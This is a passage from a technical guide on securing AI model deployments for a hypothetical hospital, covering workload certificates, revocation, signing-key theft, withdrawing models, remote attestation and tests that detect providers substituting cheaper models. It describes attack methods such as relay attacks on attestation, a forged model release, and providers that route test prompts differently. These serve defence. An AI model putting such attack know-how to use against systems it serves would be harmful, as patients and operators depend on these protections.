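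Each program needs a certificate for this, and Kubernetes may start and stop workers many times a day. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, was designed for such systems. It gives each program an identity in the form of a web-style address, such as `spiffe://hospital.example/letters/worker`, which appears in an X.509 certificate. The standard's reference software, SPIRE, consists of a central server, which can act as the private CA, and an agent on every machine. A new worker gets its certificate as follows:

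1. Staff register a rule in advance: pods with a certain service account (a Kubernetes identity for programs) may have the worker identity.
2. The agent proves to the central server which machine it runs on, for example with a signed document from the cloud provider. The server signs a certificate for each identity that the machine's programs may have, and the agent keeps these certificates ready with their private keys. Each lasts one hour by default.
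3. The worker starts and asks the agent for an identity through a local connection. It doesn't need a password.
4. The agent asks the operating system which process is calling and asks Kubernetes which pod that process belongs to. It compares the answers with the registered rule.
5. If they match, the agent passes the worker the certificate, private key and trust roots, and supplies a new certificate about halfway through the hour.

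If Kubernetes starts 20 more workers to meet rising demand, those on the same machine share one certificate and key, and each machine has its own pair. If the hospital instead put a single pair into the container image, anyone able to download the image could pose as a worker. A new worker should report itself ready only after it has its certificate, or the router will send it requests that fail.

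As with signatures, the receiving program has to check the exact identity in the certificate as well as the issuer. Otherwise, a program in the billing department could connect to the workers with its own certificate.

One-hour certificates limit how long a stolen key is useful, but they make the service depend on the private CA staying available. If the central server goes offline, each agent can keep handing out the certificates it already holds, even to newly started workers on its machine. The first of these certificates expire after about 30 minutes, and a machine added during the outage can't get any. A 24-hour certificate renewed at the halfway point would give staff at least 12 hours to repair the CA, but it would also give a thief longer to use a stolen key. Running several copies of the central server is usually better than extending the lifetime by much.

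A worker's identity, like an endpoint certificate, doesn't depend on the weights it has loaded, so a worker running version 2 in a matching pod would get the same identity.

### The end of client authentication in public certificates

Some organisations have used certificates from public CAs for mutual TLS. This worked because a certificate's extended key usage field could list both server authentication (serverAuth) and client authentication (clientAuth). Chrome's rules for CAs are ending the practice. According to Encryption Consulting's *Understanding Chrome’s Root Program Policy v1.8*, new intermediate certificates have had to be for servers only since 15 June 2026, and the same will apply to new website certificates from 15 March 2027. Some CAs acted earlier. For example, ZeroSSL removed clientAuth from new certificates in October 2025.

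DigiCert tells customers that ordinary websites need no changes but that users of mutual TLS have to act. Suppose the hospital's gateway sends some requests to an outside AI provider and identifies itself with the certificate for api.hospital.example. After a routine renewal, the certificate lists only serverAuth, and the provider's server rejects it. The clinics can still reach the hospital's endpoint, so staff may not suspect that the renewal caused the failure.

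Session border controllers, which link phone systems to Microsoft Teams, face a similar problem. They connect to Microsoft's servers as TLS clients, and many public CAs will stop issuing the certificates they use for this. *With any luck, impact will be minimal* (Buff, 2025) quotes a Microsoft notice about these devices.

The usual remedy is a private CA. The AI provider could issue client certificates to its customers, which would let it control both issuance and verification. Or it could accept certificates from the hospital's CA, after installing the hospital's root certificate and trusting it only for the hospital's account. Chrome's policy doesn't apply to private CAs, so the hospital's SPIFFE certificates can still list both server and client authentication.

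### Replacing a certificate without dropping requests

A TLS client normally checks the server's certificate only when it opens a connection, so a response that is still streaming when the certificate expires will arrive in full. Restarting the server to install a new certificate would cut the response off.

Many servers avoid this with a hot reload, in which the program reads the new certificate while running. New connections use the new certificate, and existing ones continue undisturbed. Both certificates are valid during the changeover because the client renews well before expiry. If the new one is faulty, staff can put the old one back while they find the cause.

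If a program can't reload its certificate while running, the operator has to drain and restart it. The router stops sending it requests, and the operator restarts it once it has finished its current answers. This is slow for a GPU worker, which has to load 140 GB of weights again, and impractical with one-hour certificates, which would force a restart at least every hour. The hospital can instead run a small proxy beside each worker to handle TLS, so that certificate changes never affect the program that holds the weights.

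A router may keep the same connection to a worker open for days to avoid the overhead of opening new ones. The one-hour lifetime of the worker's certificate then gives little protection, because neither side checks the certificate again while the connection stays open. The hospital should set a maximum age for connections and let answers in progress finish before closing them.

#### Clients that expect a particular key

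Some clients pin a certificate or key, accepting only that one even if a trusted CA has issued another for the same name. Pinning protects them against a CA's mistakes, but a client that pins a certificate will reject the new one at every renewal. If the client pins the server's public key instead, the operator can renew the certificate and keep the same key, but anyone who has stolen the private key can then keep using it. A safer method is to create the next key early and have clients accept both keys before the server switches.

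Clients that pin an intermediate CA will fail when the operator changes CA, which many operators now have to do because of Chrome's rule. Changing the key type can also break these clients. Google Trust Services' *August 2025* (2025), a notice to customers, announced that many Google services would switch from RSA, an older signature algorithm, to ECDSA, and gave separate advice for clients that pin certificates. In December 2026, Google Trust Services recommended RSA certificates to its customers as a way to avoid P-256 CAs.

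Internal clients can simply trust the hospital's own root and check the server's name. When the hospital replaces that root, it has to install the new root on every client before any server uses a certificate issued from it, and keep the old root on the clients until the last certificate issued from it has expired.

Old apps may also reject a new certificate because of its transparency timestamps, which some apps check against a built-in or downloaded list of approved logs. Google's *Certificate Transparency* explains that logs on version 2 of its list can't provide the necessary timestamps for certificates expiring on or after 1 January 2027. The cut-off for version 3 is 1 July 2027. As a last resort, Google is adding stand-in logs to the old lists so that these apps keep working. The stand-ins don't record any certificates, and anyone can download their private keys, so their timestamps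 don't show that a certificate is in a public log.

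## Revoking a certificate, a signing key or a model

A certificate normally stops working on its expiry date, but a theft or a fault may require action sooner. The word "revocation" is used for three different actions. If the hospital revokes the certificate for api.hospital.example, clients should refuse any server that presents it. If the publisher revokes its signing certificate, users have to decide which of its past signatures they still accept. If the hospital withdraws a model, its servers must refuse the model's files even though their signatures are still valid.

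### Endpoint certificates

Suppose a thief copies the private key for api.hospital.example. The hospital can install a new key and certificate within minutes and ask the CA to revoke the old certificate. But the old certificate still passes every mathematical check, so a thief who can redirect a clinic's traffic can pose as the hospital until the revocation reaches the clinic's software.

CAs publish this information in certificate revocation lists (CRLs), signed lists of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) counts about 3,000 active lists from the CAs that Firefox trusts. They total 300 MB, and a client would have to download them again regularly.

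The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) avoids the download by letting the client ask the CA about one certificate and receive a signed answer. Mozilla found that this delayed a new connection by a median of 100 milliseconds. The request also showed the CA which site the user was visiting. Most requests were unencrypted, so anyone watching the network could see this too.

Browsers usually connected even when a CA's server didn't answer a revocation check, because the servers were too unreliable for browsers to require an answer. text/plain's *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022) points out that an attacker who controls the connection can therefore defeat the check by blocking the request. Someone who has stolen an endpoint's key can usually do this, since the key is of little use to anyone who can't intercept or redirect traffic. In 2018, Microsoft's Edge team decided to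 stop making online checks for most certificates.

In OCSP stapling, the server fetches the CA's answer and sends it with the certificate. This protects privacy, but an impostor can leave the answer out. CAs could add a "Must-Staple" entry to a certificate, which meant that browsers should refuse the certificate if no answer came with it. According to Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, few browsers ever supported the entry, and popular web servers handled stapling in ways that risked downtime. The CA/Browser Forum made OCSP optional for public CAs in August 2023, and Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP servers on 6 August 2025.

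#### Lists that browsers download

Browsers now fetch revocation data in advance. Chrome receives a hand-picked list of about 600 kB, which by Mozilla's count covers 35,000 of some 4 million revocations, or about 1%. Firefox's system, CRLite, covers every revoked certificate that appears in the certificate transparency logs. It has run on desktop computers since Firefox 137, and Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) reports Android support from version 145.

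CRLite needs only about 300 kB a day because it stores two compact filters instead of serial numbers. The first filter flags certificates that may be revoked, including some that are not. Mozilla can find these false positives in advance because the logs list the certificates Firefox will encounter, and the second filter removes them. Mozilla covers all revocations because CAs give no reason for about half of them, so nobody can reliably select the dangerous ones.

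#### Clients written in Python or Go

Programs that call an AI service usually have no such list. According to the documentation for *ssl*, Python's standard TLS library, the default settings don't check CRLs. A developer can turn on the check, but then someone must keep downloading current lists from the certificate's issuer for the program to load, or every connection fails.

Go's documentation warns that its standard verification function "doesn't do any revocation checking". If a program leaves the choice of trust roots to the operating system, the system's own verifier may check the certificate instead and behave differently. Go programs can read a stapled OCSP response, but Cossack Labs notes that they don't process it by default. An add-on package, *revoke* (2024), checks both CRLs and OCSP. By default, it accepts the certificate if it can't get an answer, which is the same weakness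 that browsers had.

A clinic's Python program could therefore keep sending clinical notes to an impostor after Firefox had started rejecting the same certificate. Such programs accept a revoked certificate until it expires. A thief who copies a key when its certificate is issued can use it against them for up to 200 days with the longest-lived public certificate, 6 days with Let's Encrypt's shortest, and an hour with the hospital's internal ones.

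Short lifetimes work only if the thief can't renew the certificate, so staff should also replace the hospital's DNS credentials and search the transparency logs for certificates they didn't order. In an emergency, the hospital can also move the service to a new domain name. Unless the stolen certificate is a wildcard that covers the new name, the thief can't use it against clinics that have updated their settings.

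### The revocation date of a signing certificate

Revoking a signing certificate can invalidate signatures on harmless models as well, but the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly‐Trusted Code Signing Certificates* (2026) limit the damage with a date. A CA may backdate the revocation to the time when the certificate first became untrustworthy, and software should still accept signatures with an earlier trusted timestamp. If t is the time in the timestamp and d is the revocation date, a signature survives if

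t < d

A signature without a timestamp has no provable t, so a cautious verifier rejects it.

Take a publisher that runs its own CA and keeps its signing key in a file on a build server, which the Forum would not allow for a public certificate. A thief copies the file on day 0, and the publisher finds out on day 9. In between, the thief signs a doctored "version 3.1", and the publisher signs the real version 4. The choice of date decides which models still verify:

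| Signature | Timestamp | Revoked from day 0 | Revoked from day 9 | Revoked from date of issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3, genuine | Months before the theft | Valid | Valid | Rejected |
| Version 3.1, doctored | Day 3 | Rejected | Valid | Rejected |
| Version 4, genuine | Day 5 | Rejected | Valid | Rejected |
| Version 2, genuine | None | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

If the publisher revokes the certificate as of day 9, the date of discovery, the doctored model stays trusted indefinitely. If the publisher uses the certificate's date of issue instead, version 3 stops verifying, and servers at hospitals that run it may not restart. Day 0 is the right date, although the publisher then has to sign version 4 again with a new key.

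The publisher may not know when the theft happened. The Forum recommends using the earliest date of suspected compromise. If that date is too early, the publisher has to sign some genuine models again, but this is safer than choosing a date that is too late, which leaves forgeries in use.

*The Broken Shield*, a 2018 study of code signing on Windows, found that CAs had improperly revoked 5% of compromised certificates, and that 5% of the signed malware still had valid signatures. The study also warns CAs not to remove expired certificates from their revocation lists. Timestamped signatures can remain valid after a signing certificate expires, so its entry still matters, unlike that of an expired web server certificate.

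A public CA must revoke a signing certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that someone has stolen the key or used it to sign malicious code. But it only has to issue a new certificate revocation list every seven days, so a user who relies on the list could still accept a model signed with that key eight days after the CA received the evidence. The publisher can normally get a replacement certificate after one such theft. After two, CAs may not issue another unless the supplier of the software that relies on it, such as an operating system, expressly allows it.

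### Ten-minute certificates

Sigstore's certificates expire long before anyone could revoke them, and the signatures made with them stay valid. If an attacker takes over the account release@publisher.example, the hospital has to change its own rules about which signatures it accepts. Sigstore's *Don’t Panic* gives a procedure for this, written for software containers, that also suits models:

1. Remove the account from the list of accepted signers, so that servers refuse anything only that account signed.
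2. Replace whatever is already running with versions known to be good.
3. Search Rekor for every entry under the account, and have its real owner point out the false ones.

Step 1 also blocks the genuine version 3 if it has no other accepted signature, so staff may need to approve its digest separately first. The search in step 3 lists the digest and time of each logged signature, which a publisher whose conventional key was stolen doesn't have. A publisher that monitors the log can start earlier. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work to prepare the monitoring tool rekor-monitor for regular use.

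Once the owner has recovered the account, the hospital can accept its signatures again, because the attacker has no long-term key. The hospital should still refuse either the false digests or everything signed during the takeover. Refusing by date requires clients that have the fix for the Ed25519 flaw, which let attackers attach an old timestamp to a new file.

If Sigstore's own keys were stolen, it would need a new trust root. Sigstore distributes its trust root through The Update Framework and can mark a key as compromised from a certain time, so signatures made before then still verify, as with the revocation date of an ordinary certificate. Clients have to fetch the update, however, and a participant in Python's discussion of *PEP 761* observed that no signing system can discover new revocations while offline. If the hospital's GPU workers have no internet access, staff must bring in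 the new trust root themselves.

### Withdrawing a signed model

Suppose doctors discover that version 2 of a model sometimes writes milligrams where the notes say micrograms. Nobody has stolen a key or altered a file, so the publisher's signature on version 2 still verifies. The signature identifies who signed the file but doesn't indicate whether anyone should still use it. Revoking the certificate would be the wrong remedy because the same certificate may also cover version 3.

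An attacker who can't forge a signature may still be able to put version 2 back in service, which is called a rollback attack. Staff could also bring version 2 back by accident, for example by restoring an old configuration after a crash.

#### Lists of digests

A deny-list contains the digests of models that servers must refuse. Adding a digest is quick and doesn't affect other models. However, the 4-bit copy of version 2 has a different digest, as does any adapted or merged version, so staff have to find and list them all. A thief with a signing key can also sign models with new digests faster than staff can list them.

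An allow-list contains only the digests of models that servers may load, so staff can withdraw version 2 by deleting one line. Servers also reject forgeries and forgotten copies, even if nobody knows they exist. The hospital's existing signed approvals work similarly, but deleting one doesn't affect copies elsewhere. If an approval ran until 15 June 2027 and the hospital withdrew it on 1 September 2026, anyone with a copy could keep using it for another 287 days.

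Approvals that expire sooner reduce that period, but the safety group can't review every model each week. The hospital could instead have the group review each model once a year and have an automated service sign a daily statement of which approvals are still in force.

#### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) provides a tested design for such a service. A registry that uses it publishes four kinds of signed file, each with a version number and an expiry date. The root file lists the keys allowed to sign the other three. For the hospital, the others might look like this on the day after it withdraws version 2:

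```
timestamp   no. 412   expires in 1 day     snapshot no. 8 is current
snapshot    no. 8     expires in 7 days    targets no. 8 is current
targets     no. 8     expires in 90 days   model version 3: sizes and digests
```

The previous targets file, no. 7, also listed model version 2. If an attacker sends no. 7 to a server that has already stored no. 8, the server rejects it, because the numbers may only go up. The attacker might instead hide no. 8 from a server that has seen only no. 7, which TUF calls a freeze attack. The attack fails after a day, when the server's timestamp file expires and no newer one has arrived.

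A server may install only the models listed in the targets file. TUF's version numbers protect only the list itself, so TUF will not block model version 2 until staff remove it from the list.

A new Kubernetes pod may start with an empty disk and no record of no. 8, so it would accept no. 7 until the old timestamp expired. The hospital can keep the TUF files on the machine, outside the pod, or shorten the timestamp's lifetime. The hospital also has to decide what a server does when the files expire, because TUF leaves that choice to the software that uses it. If servers refuse to load any model once the files expire, they won't be able to restart when the registry has been offline for more than a day.

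Nesbitt explains that a thief who steals the timestamp key, the only key that has to be online, can't change the list of models. But the thief could keep confirming an old list as current, which would hide a withdrawal from servers that haven't yet heard of it. The thief can't sign a new snapshot file, so this works only until the old one expires, within seven days in this example. The hospital would replace the stolen key by publishing a new root file signed with its offline root keys. A thief who also controlled the registry could withhold that file, but the old snapshot would still expire on time.

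#### Copies in memory

A server checks these lists only when it downloads or loads a model. If it already has version 2 in GPU memory, it keeps running that version, possibly for weeks, after staff have deleted it from every list. The hospital has to find and restart those servers, but it can't restart machines it doesn't control. A publisher that has released its weights to the public can't restart its users' machines either, so it can only announce the fault and hope that users act on it.

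### A key stolen on day 0 and discovered on day 9

The thief who copied the publisher's key uploads version 3.1 to the download site on day 3. This version omits allergies when the notes contain a certain phrase. The hospital imports it on day 4, and the signature verifies. The tests don't include the phrase, so the safety group approves the model, and on day 6 some of the GPU workers begin to run it. On day 9 a customer asks the publisher about version 3.1. The publisher never released that version, so it telephones the hospital.

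| Action, in order | What it closes | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The hospital stops importing models signed with the stolen key | New forgeries | Version 3.1 is already in the registry |
| 2. It takes 3.1 off the allow-list and withdraws the approval | New or restarted workers loading 3.1 | Workers with 3.1 in memory |
| 3. It drains those workers and restarts them with version 3 | New letters from the altered model | Letters already written |
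| 4. The publisher revokes the certificate from day 0 and issues a new CRL | Use of 3.1 by other customers whose software checks the list | Customers whose software doesn't check |
| 5. It warns all customers, giving the digest of 3.1 | Use of 3.1 by customers who act on the warning | Customers it can't reach |
| 6. It creates a new key in a hardware device and confirms the public key by telephone | The lack of a trusted way to sign releases | Version 4 has only the old signature |
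| 7. It compares version 4 with an archived copy and signs it again | Rejection of a genuine model | Nothing for version 4 |
| 8. Doctors recheck the letters that 3.1 drafted | Errors in patients' records | Harm that has already occurred |

Step 2 has to come before step 3, or Kubernetes might replace a stopped worker with a new one that loads version 3.1 again. The block in step 1 should apply only to imports, because version 3 was also signed with the stolen key. If the workers refused all of that key's signatures, none of them could restart with version 3. Once the publisher has revoked the certificate, the hospital can check for a timestamp from before day 0 instead.

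The hospital's endpoint certificate is probably safe, because the thief took only a signing key. But if version 3.1 came with its own loading code, that code could have copied the TLS key of each worker it ran on. The workers' certificates last an hour, so the copied keys become useless within an hour of step 3. Staff would still have to check those machines for anything the code changed.

Step 8 depends on the hospital's records. If the server logged the model's digest with every letter, staff can pick out the letters that version 3.1 drafted. Without that log, doctors have to recheck every letter from day 6 onwards, including those that version 3 drafted.

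## Proving which model an endpoint is running

Suppose the hospital stops running its own GPUs and pays an outside company to run version 3. The company has verified the publisher's signature and has a valid endpoint certificate, so the hospital's programs connect to the right server over a secure TLS connection. But the programs receive only text, and the connection would look the same if the company were running a 4-bit copy of version 3 or a smaller, cheaper model.

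Some sellers appear to substitute models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. The answers from 11 endpoints didn't match the typical output, or "fingerprint", of the advertised model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official service and about 37% through each reseller. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match with another model supports a suspicion of substitution but doesn't prove it.

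Remote attestation can provide stronger evidence. It requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor or GPU that can sign a report of what it has loaded.

### From measurement to decision

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an IETF document also known as RFC 9334, give names to the participants. The company's server is the attester, which produces evidence about itself. A verifier judges the evidence, and the hospital's program is the relying party, which acts on the verdict. The chip maker is an endorser, because it vouches for the key that signs the evidence. The process has five steps:

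1. When the server starts, each layer of software measures the next before running it. The firmware hashes the bootloader, for example, and the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel. Later layers can't change the digests already recorded.
2. The hospital's program sends a nonce, a random number used only once, so that the company can't reply with an old report.
3. The TEE signs a report that contains the measurements and the nonce, using a key that stays inside the hardware.
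4. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificate chain to the chip maker, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
5. The hospital's program reads the result and decides whether to send the clinical notes.

The report can reach the verifier in two ways. In the background-check model, the hospital's program forwards the report to the verifier. In the passport model, the server sends the report to the verifier in advance and shows the result to every client. Clients then don't have to contact the verifier, but the result may be older. The hospital should run or choose the verifier, because if the company ran it, the hospital would again be relying on the company's word.

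A matching measurement would prove little if the company's administrators could alter the program afterwards. According to Anthropic's paper on confidential inference (running models inside TEEs), a TEE disables debugging features such as breakpoints, so nobody can use them to watch or change the program.

### Why the weights need their own measurement

The processor measures the software that a protected machine starts with, but the server reads the weights from disk later. Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential inference, points out that a basic attestation report doesn't cover the weights, so every value in the report could be correct while the server ran a different version of the model.

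Tinfoil measures a digest of the weights at startup, together with the code that will check the weights against it. Its Modelwrap tool packs a model's files into a read-only disk image and builds a hash tree over blocks of 4,096 bytes. The root hash goes into the kernel's startup settings, which the processor measures. When the serving program reads the weights, a Linux feature called dm-verity checks every block against the root hash and returns an error if one doesn't match.

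The tree stays shallow because each 4,096-byte block holds 128 digests of 32 bytes. A 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks, and four levels are enough because 128⁴ is about 268 million. The extra storage is

1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.8%

which matches Tinfoil's measurements. Checking blocks as the program reads them also closes the gap between a load-time check and the use of the files.

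The root hash of the disk image differs from the digest b71e in the hospital's approval because the image packs the same files differently. The hospital can verify the publisher's signature, build the image itself and add the new root hash to the approval. This is safer than relying on Modelwrap to download the files and compare them with Hugging Face's checksums. If a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can use the root hash to see whether the model has changed, but not to identify it.

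The hospital also needs to know what the serving program does. A program could attach the right disk image and then send prompts to another model elsewhere, or load an adapter from the network. So someone has to inspect the program's source code and confirm that the measured program was built from it. Tinfoil records the model's root hash, the program's container images and other settings in one configuration file, and includes that file's digest in the startup measurement.

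### Adding the GPU's report

A report from the main processor doesn't establish that the GPU is genuine or runs approved firmware. Birkholz and colleagues use the term "composite device" for a machine whose parts each produce their own evidence, which a lead attester collects for the verifier. Their example is a router with several circuit boards, but the structure also suits a protected virtual machine that collects a report from its GPU.

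Cohere, an AI company, checks both the processor and the GPU in its confidential deployments. The processor evidence covers the firmware, boot process, kernel, main file system and a policy that limits which containers may run. For the GPU, the verifier compares measurements with reference values, and the results also list the driver and firmware versions.

The two reports have to come from the same machine, or the company could combine a processor report from one server with a GPU report from another. The connection between the two chips also needs protection. Spoczynski and Melara's design depends on Intel's planned TDX Connect, which would extend the processor's protected area to the GPU and create a secure channel between them.

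### Tying the report to the connection

Suppose the company runs version 3 on one protected server and a cheaper model on a hundred ordinary servers. The hospital's program connects to an ordinary server and sends a nonce. In a relay attack, the ordinary server forwards the nonce to the protected one, receives a genuine report and returns it to the hospital. The report passes every check, but the cheaper model writes the discharge letter.

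The usual defence relies on a field in the report that software inside the TEE can fill. The software generates the server's TLS key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory, and puts a digest of the public key in the field:

```
report = Sign(TEE's key, [measurements, H(TLS public key ‖ nonce)])
```

The hospital's program compares this digest with the key the server used to open the connection. An ordinary server can still forward the report, but it can't complete the TLS handshake without the private key.

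Checking the endpoint's TLS key against the attestation report works only if the TLS connection ends inside the TEE. If the company's load balancer decrypts the traffic first, the client sees the load balancer's key, which doesn't match the one in the report.

The client also has to check the server's name, because someone else could run the same software in their own TEE and get the same measurements. Tinfoil puts a digest of the attestation report in its TLS certificate, which ties the report to the company's domain.

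#### A dispute over leaked keys

Researchers disagree about whether a digest of the TLS key is enough. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a relay attack on a well-designed system succeeds only if a private key leaks from the TEE, which would take a physical attack. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues argue in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) that TLS keys can leak in other ways. For example, a copied virtual machine might repeat the original's random numbers and generate the same key. They also cite a fault that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return poor random numbers while signalling success, though they don't claim that it broke any particular attestation system.

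Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches security protocols for attacks, to examine seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection during the TLS handshake. They found all seven insecure, including those that used the server's public key. Their analysis appears in an individual IETF draft. One supplier, Cocos AI, published an advisory in March 2026 that rated the flaw high severity. Another, Privasys, switched to post-handshake attestation in September.

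With attestation after the handshake, the client and server first set up an ordinary TLS connection. The TEE then signs a report tied to that session, and the client sends nothing confidential until it has verified the report. Tying the report to a secret shared only by the two ends of the session should prevent a relay even if someone has copied the server's long-term key. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which attests the current session without changes to the application, its TLS library or its certificates.

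A server can also repeat this kind of attestation while the connection is open. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) stresses that a report covers the server's state only at the moment of signing. This matters when a connection lasts for days, especially if the server can change models without restarting. The paper lists model weights among what a report made before or during the handshake can't cover. Tinfoil's design partly avoids this problem because the processor measures the root hash at startup.

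Attestation convinces the client at the time but may leave no evidence for an auditor who examines a letter a year later. The IETF draft on model lifecycles therefore proposes signing each answer to link the answer to a model version. If the company holds the signing key on an ordinary server, the signature proves only that the company claimed to use version 3. The hospital would have better evidence if the key existed only inside an attested TEE.

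### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system, announced in 2024, that handles requests too complex for the models on Apple devices. The device encrypts each request to the keys of particular servers, so load balancers can't read it.

Apple publishes measurements of all the system's code in an append-only transparency log. A user's device sends its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log. Apple could still publish a harmful release, but it couldn't secretly run an unlisted one for a single user. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, so a release may be in service for some time before researchers can inspect it.

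The hospital would need a stricter rule than Apple's, because Apple's devices accept any release in the log and the hospital wants only one approved model. Apple gives model files the same integrity protection as the operating system, but the log exists mainly to let researchers check Apple's privacy promises.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company extends the system to Google Cloud servers with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps control of the software and maintains an append-only record of the hardware. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on keys from at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

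### Releasing weights only to approved hardware

A publisher may want evidence about the server too, before it hands over valuable weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026. The publisher encrypts the weights and signs the conditions under which a server may have the key. The server obtains the key as follows:

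1. Software in the server's TEE asks a key broker for a single-use challenge.
2. The processor, and the GPU if the conditions require it, produce evidence that covers the challenge, the running software and a temporary encryption key.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificate chains, whether anyone has revoked the certificates, and whether the evidence is recent.
4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the key to the weights so that only that server's software can read it.

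OPAQUE reported running this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the server's software in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation reports and a placeholder key. The public test suite passes 91 checks of the protocol's logic but skips the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. A publisher would still have to test the system on the machines it planned to use.

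The manifest mainly protects the publisher from its customers. If the company running version 3 obtained the key this way, the publisher would know that an approved server could decrypt the weights. The hospital would still need its own attested connection to that server, because the company could decrypt version 3 on one machine and answer the hospital's requests from another.

### What attestation costs

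Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured the cost of running a model in a TEE. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one H100 GPU:

| Measurement | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% lower |
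| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% lower |

Providers normally serve many users at once and charge by the token, so the 3% loss probably matters most to them. A doctor waiting for one letter would hardly notice the extra 11 milliseconds. Protection may slow a large model more when it is spread over several GPUs, but this test doesn't cover that case.

Attestation also delays new connections. Sardar quotes a preliminary test in which opening a TLS connection and producing a report took a median of 140 milliseconds on AMD hardware and 1,020 on Intel's. Verifying the Intel report added another 340 milliseconds. The hospital can avoid repeating this delay for every request by keeping connections open.

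Checking the weights also slows the server's startup. Tinfoil found that loading them from a fast drive took about 80% longer with dm-verity. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity has no further effect on speed.

### Physical attacks

In attacks such as TEE.fail, researchers with physical access to a server have extracted secrets that its TEE should have protected. An attacker who extracts the key that signs attestation reports can sign a report for version 3 while running any model. As Pogorelec notes, the Weight Custody Manifest has the same weakness.

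Attestation makes it much harder for an ordinary administrator or a remote intruder to substitute another model, but it is weaker against an owner willing to attack their own hardware. This is a particular problem for the hospital, because the company it wants to check owns the machines.

Chip makers generally treat attacks that require physical access as outside the protection a TEE offers. Sardar and colleagues list no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, for TEE.fail or a similar attack, wiretap.fail, although Intel and AMD published announcements about wiretap.fail.

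*TEE Anchor* proposes that the client also check that the server belongs to a trustworthy organisation whose premises make physical attacks infeasible. This check would expose a criminal who extracted a key from their own server and posed as a cloud provider, but it wouldn't help if the provider itself were dishonest. Apple's requirement for two independent vendors makes forgery harder, because an attacker who broke one vendor's hardware would still need a valid report from the other's.

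### Testing an endpoint by its answers

Most of these defences need the provider's cooperation. A client without it can send prompts and test whether the answers fit the advertised model.

Simple methods of identifying the model behind an endpoint work poorly. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit quantized copies, and accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Similar classifiers had reached about 98% when telling different models apart. Asking a model for its name doesn't reveal whether it has been quantized, and the provider can prompt it to give another name. Comparing outputs exactly also fails, because even with settings that always pick the most likely token, answers from commercial services never fully matched those from a local copy in 100 trials.

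Cai and colleagues also tried a statistical test that compares many answers from the endpoint with answers from a trusted copy. When a quantized model produced 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to each token worked better, but many services don't disclose them.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test that needs only text from the endpoint, though the tester must have the advertised model's weights. It measures how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. For the token at position t, the surprise sₜ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Hₜ is the average surprise the model would expect there, and σₜ² is the variance. The score for an answer is

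z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

An honest provider may have changed the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. This shifts the scores of all the answers together, so the test first finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero. It then flags the endpoint if too many answers still score above 3.

Mei and colleagues tested this on real services, with 200 requests per audit and another model answering about 10% of them. These are some of the detection rates:

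| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

The detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations. The test wrongly flagged ordinary honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in service charges and took two to eight minutes of GPU time.

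Most failures involved substitutes closely related to the advertised model. About 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, and for short Qwen answers the test detects a substitution only if at least eight answers have unusually high scores. An older version of the same model may not produce that many. With long answers from the developer's own copy of Qwen3.6-27B, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even when a quarter of 400 requests went to the substitute.

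The test can also miss quantized copies. Three endpoints served Qwen in a 4-bit format, and the test flagged them in at most 0.3% of audits. It would therefore probably miss a company that ran a 4-bit copy of version 3 for every request. One endpoint added its own hidden instructions to each prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A flagged endpoint may therefore have the right weights but different instructions, so the hospital should ask the company for an explanation before accusing it of fraud.

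A dishonest company could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the real model. The hospital should therefore use prompts that resemble its normal work and repeat the test at unpredictable times, since a pass covers only the period tested.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

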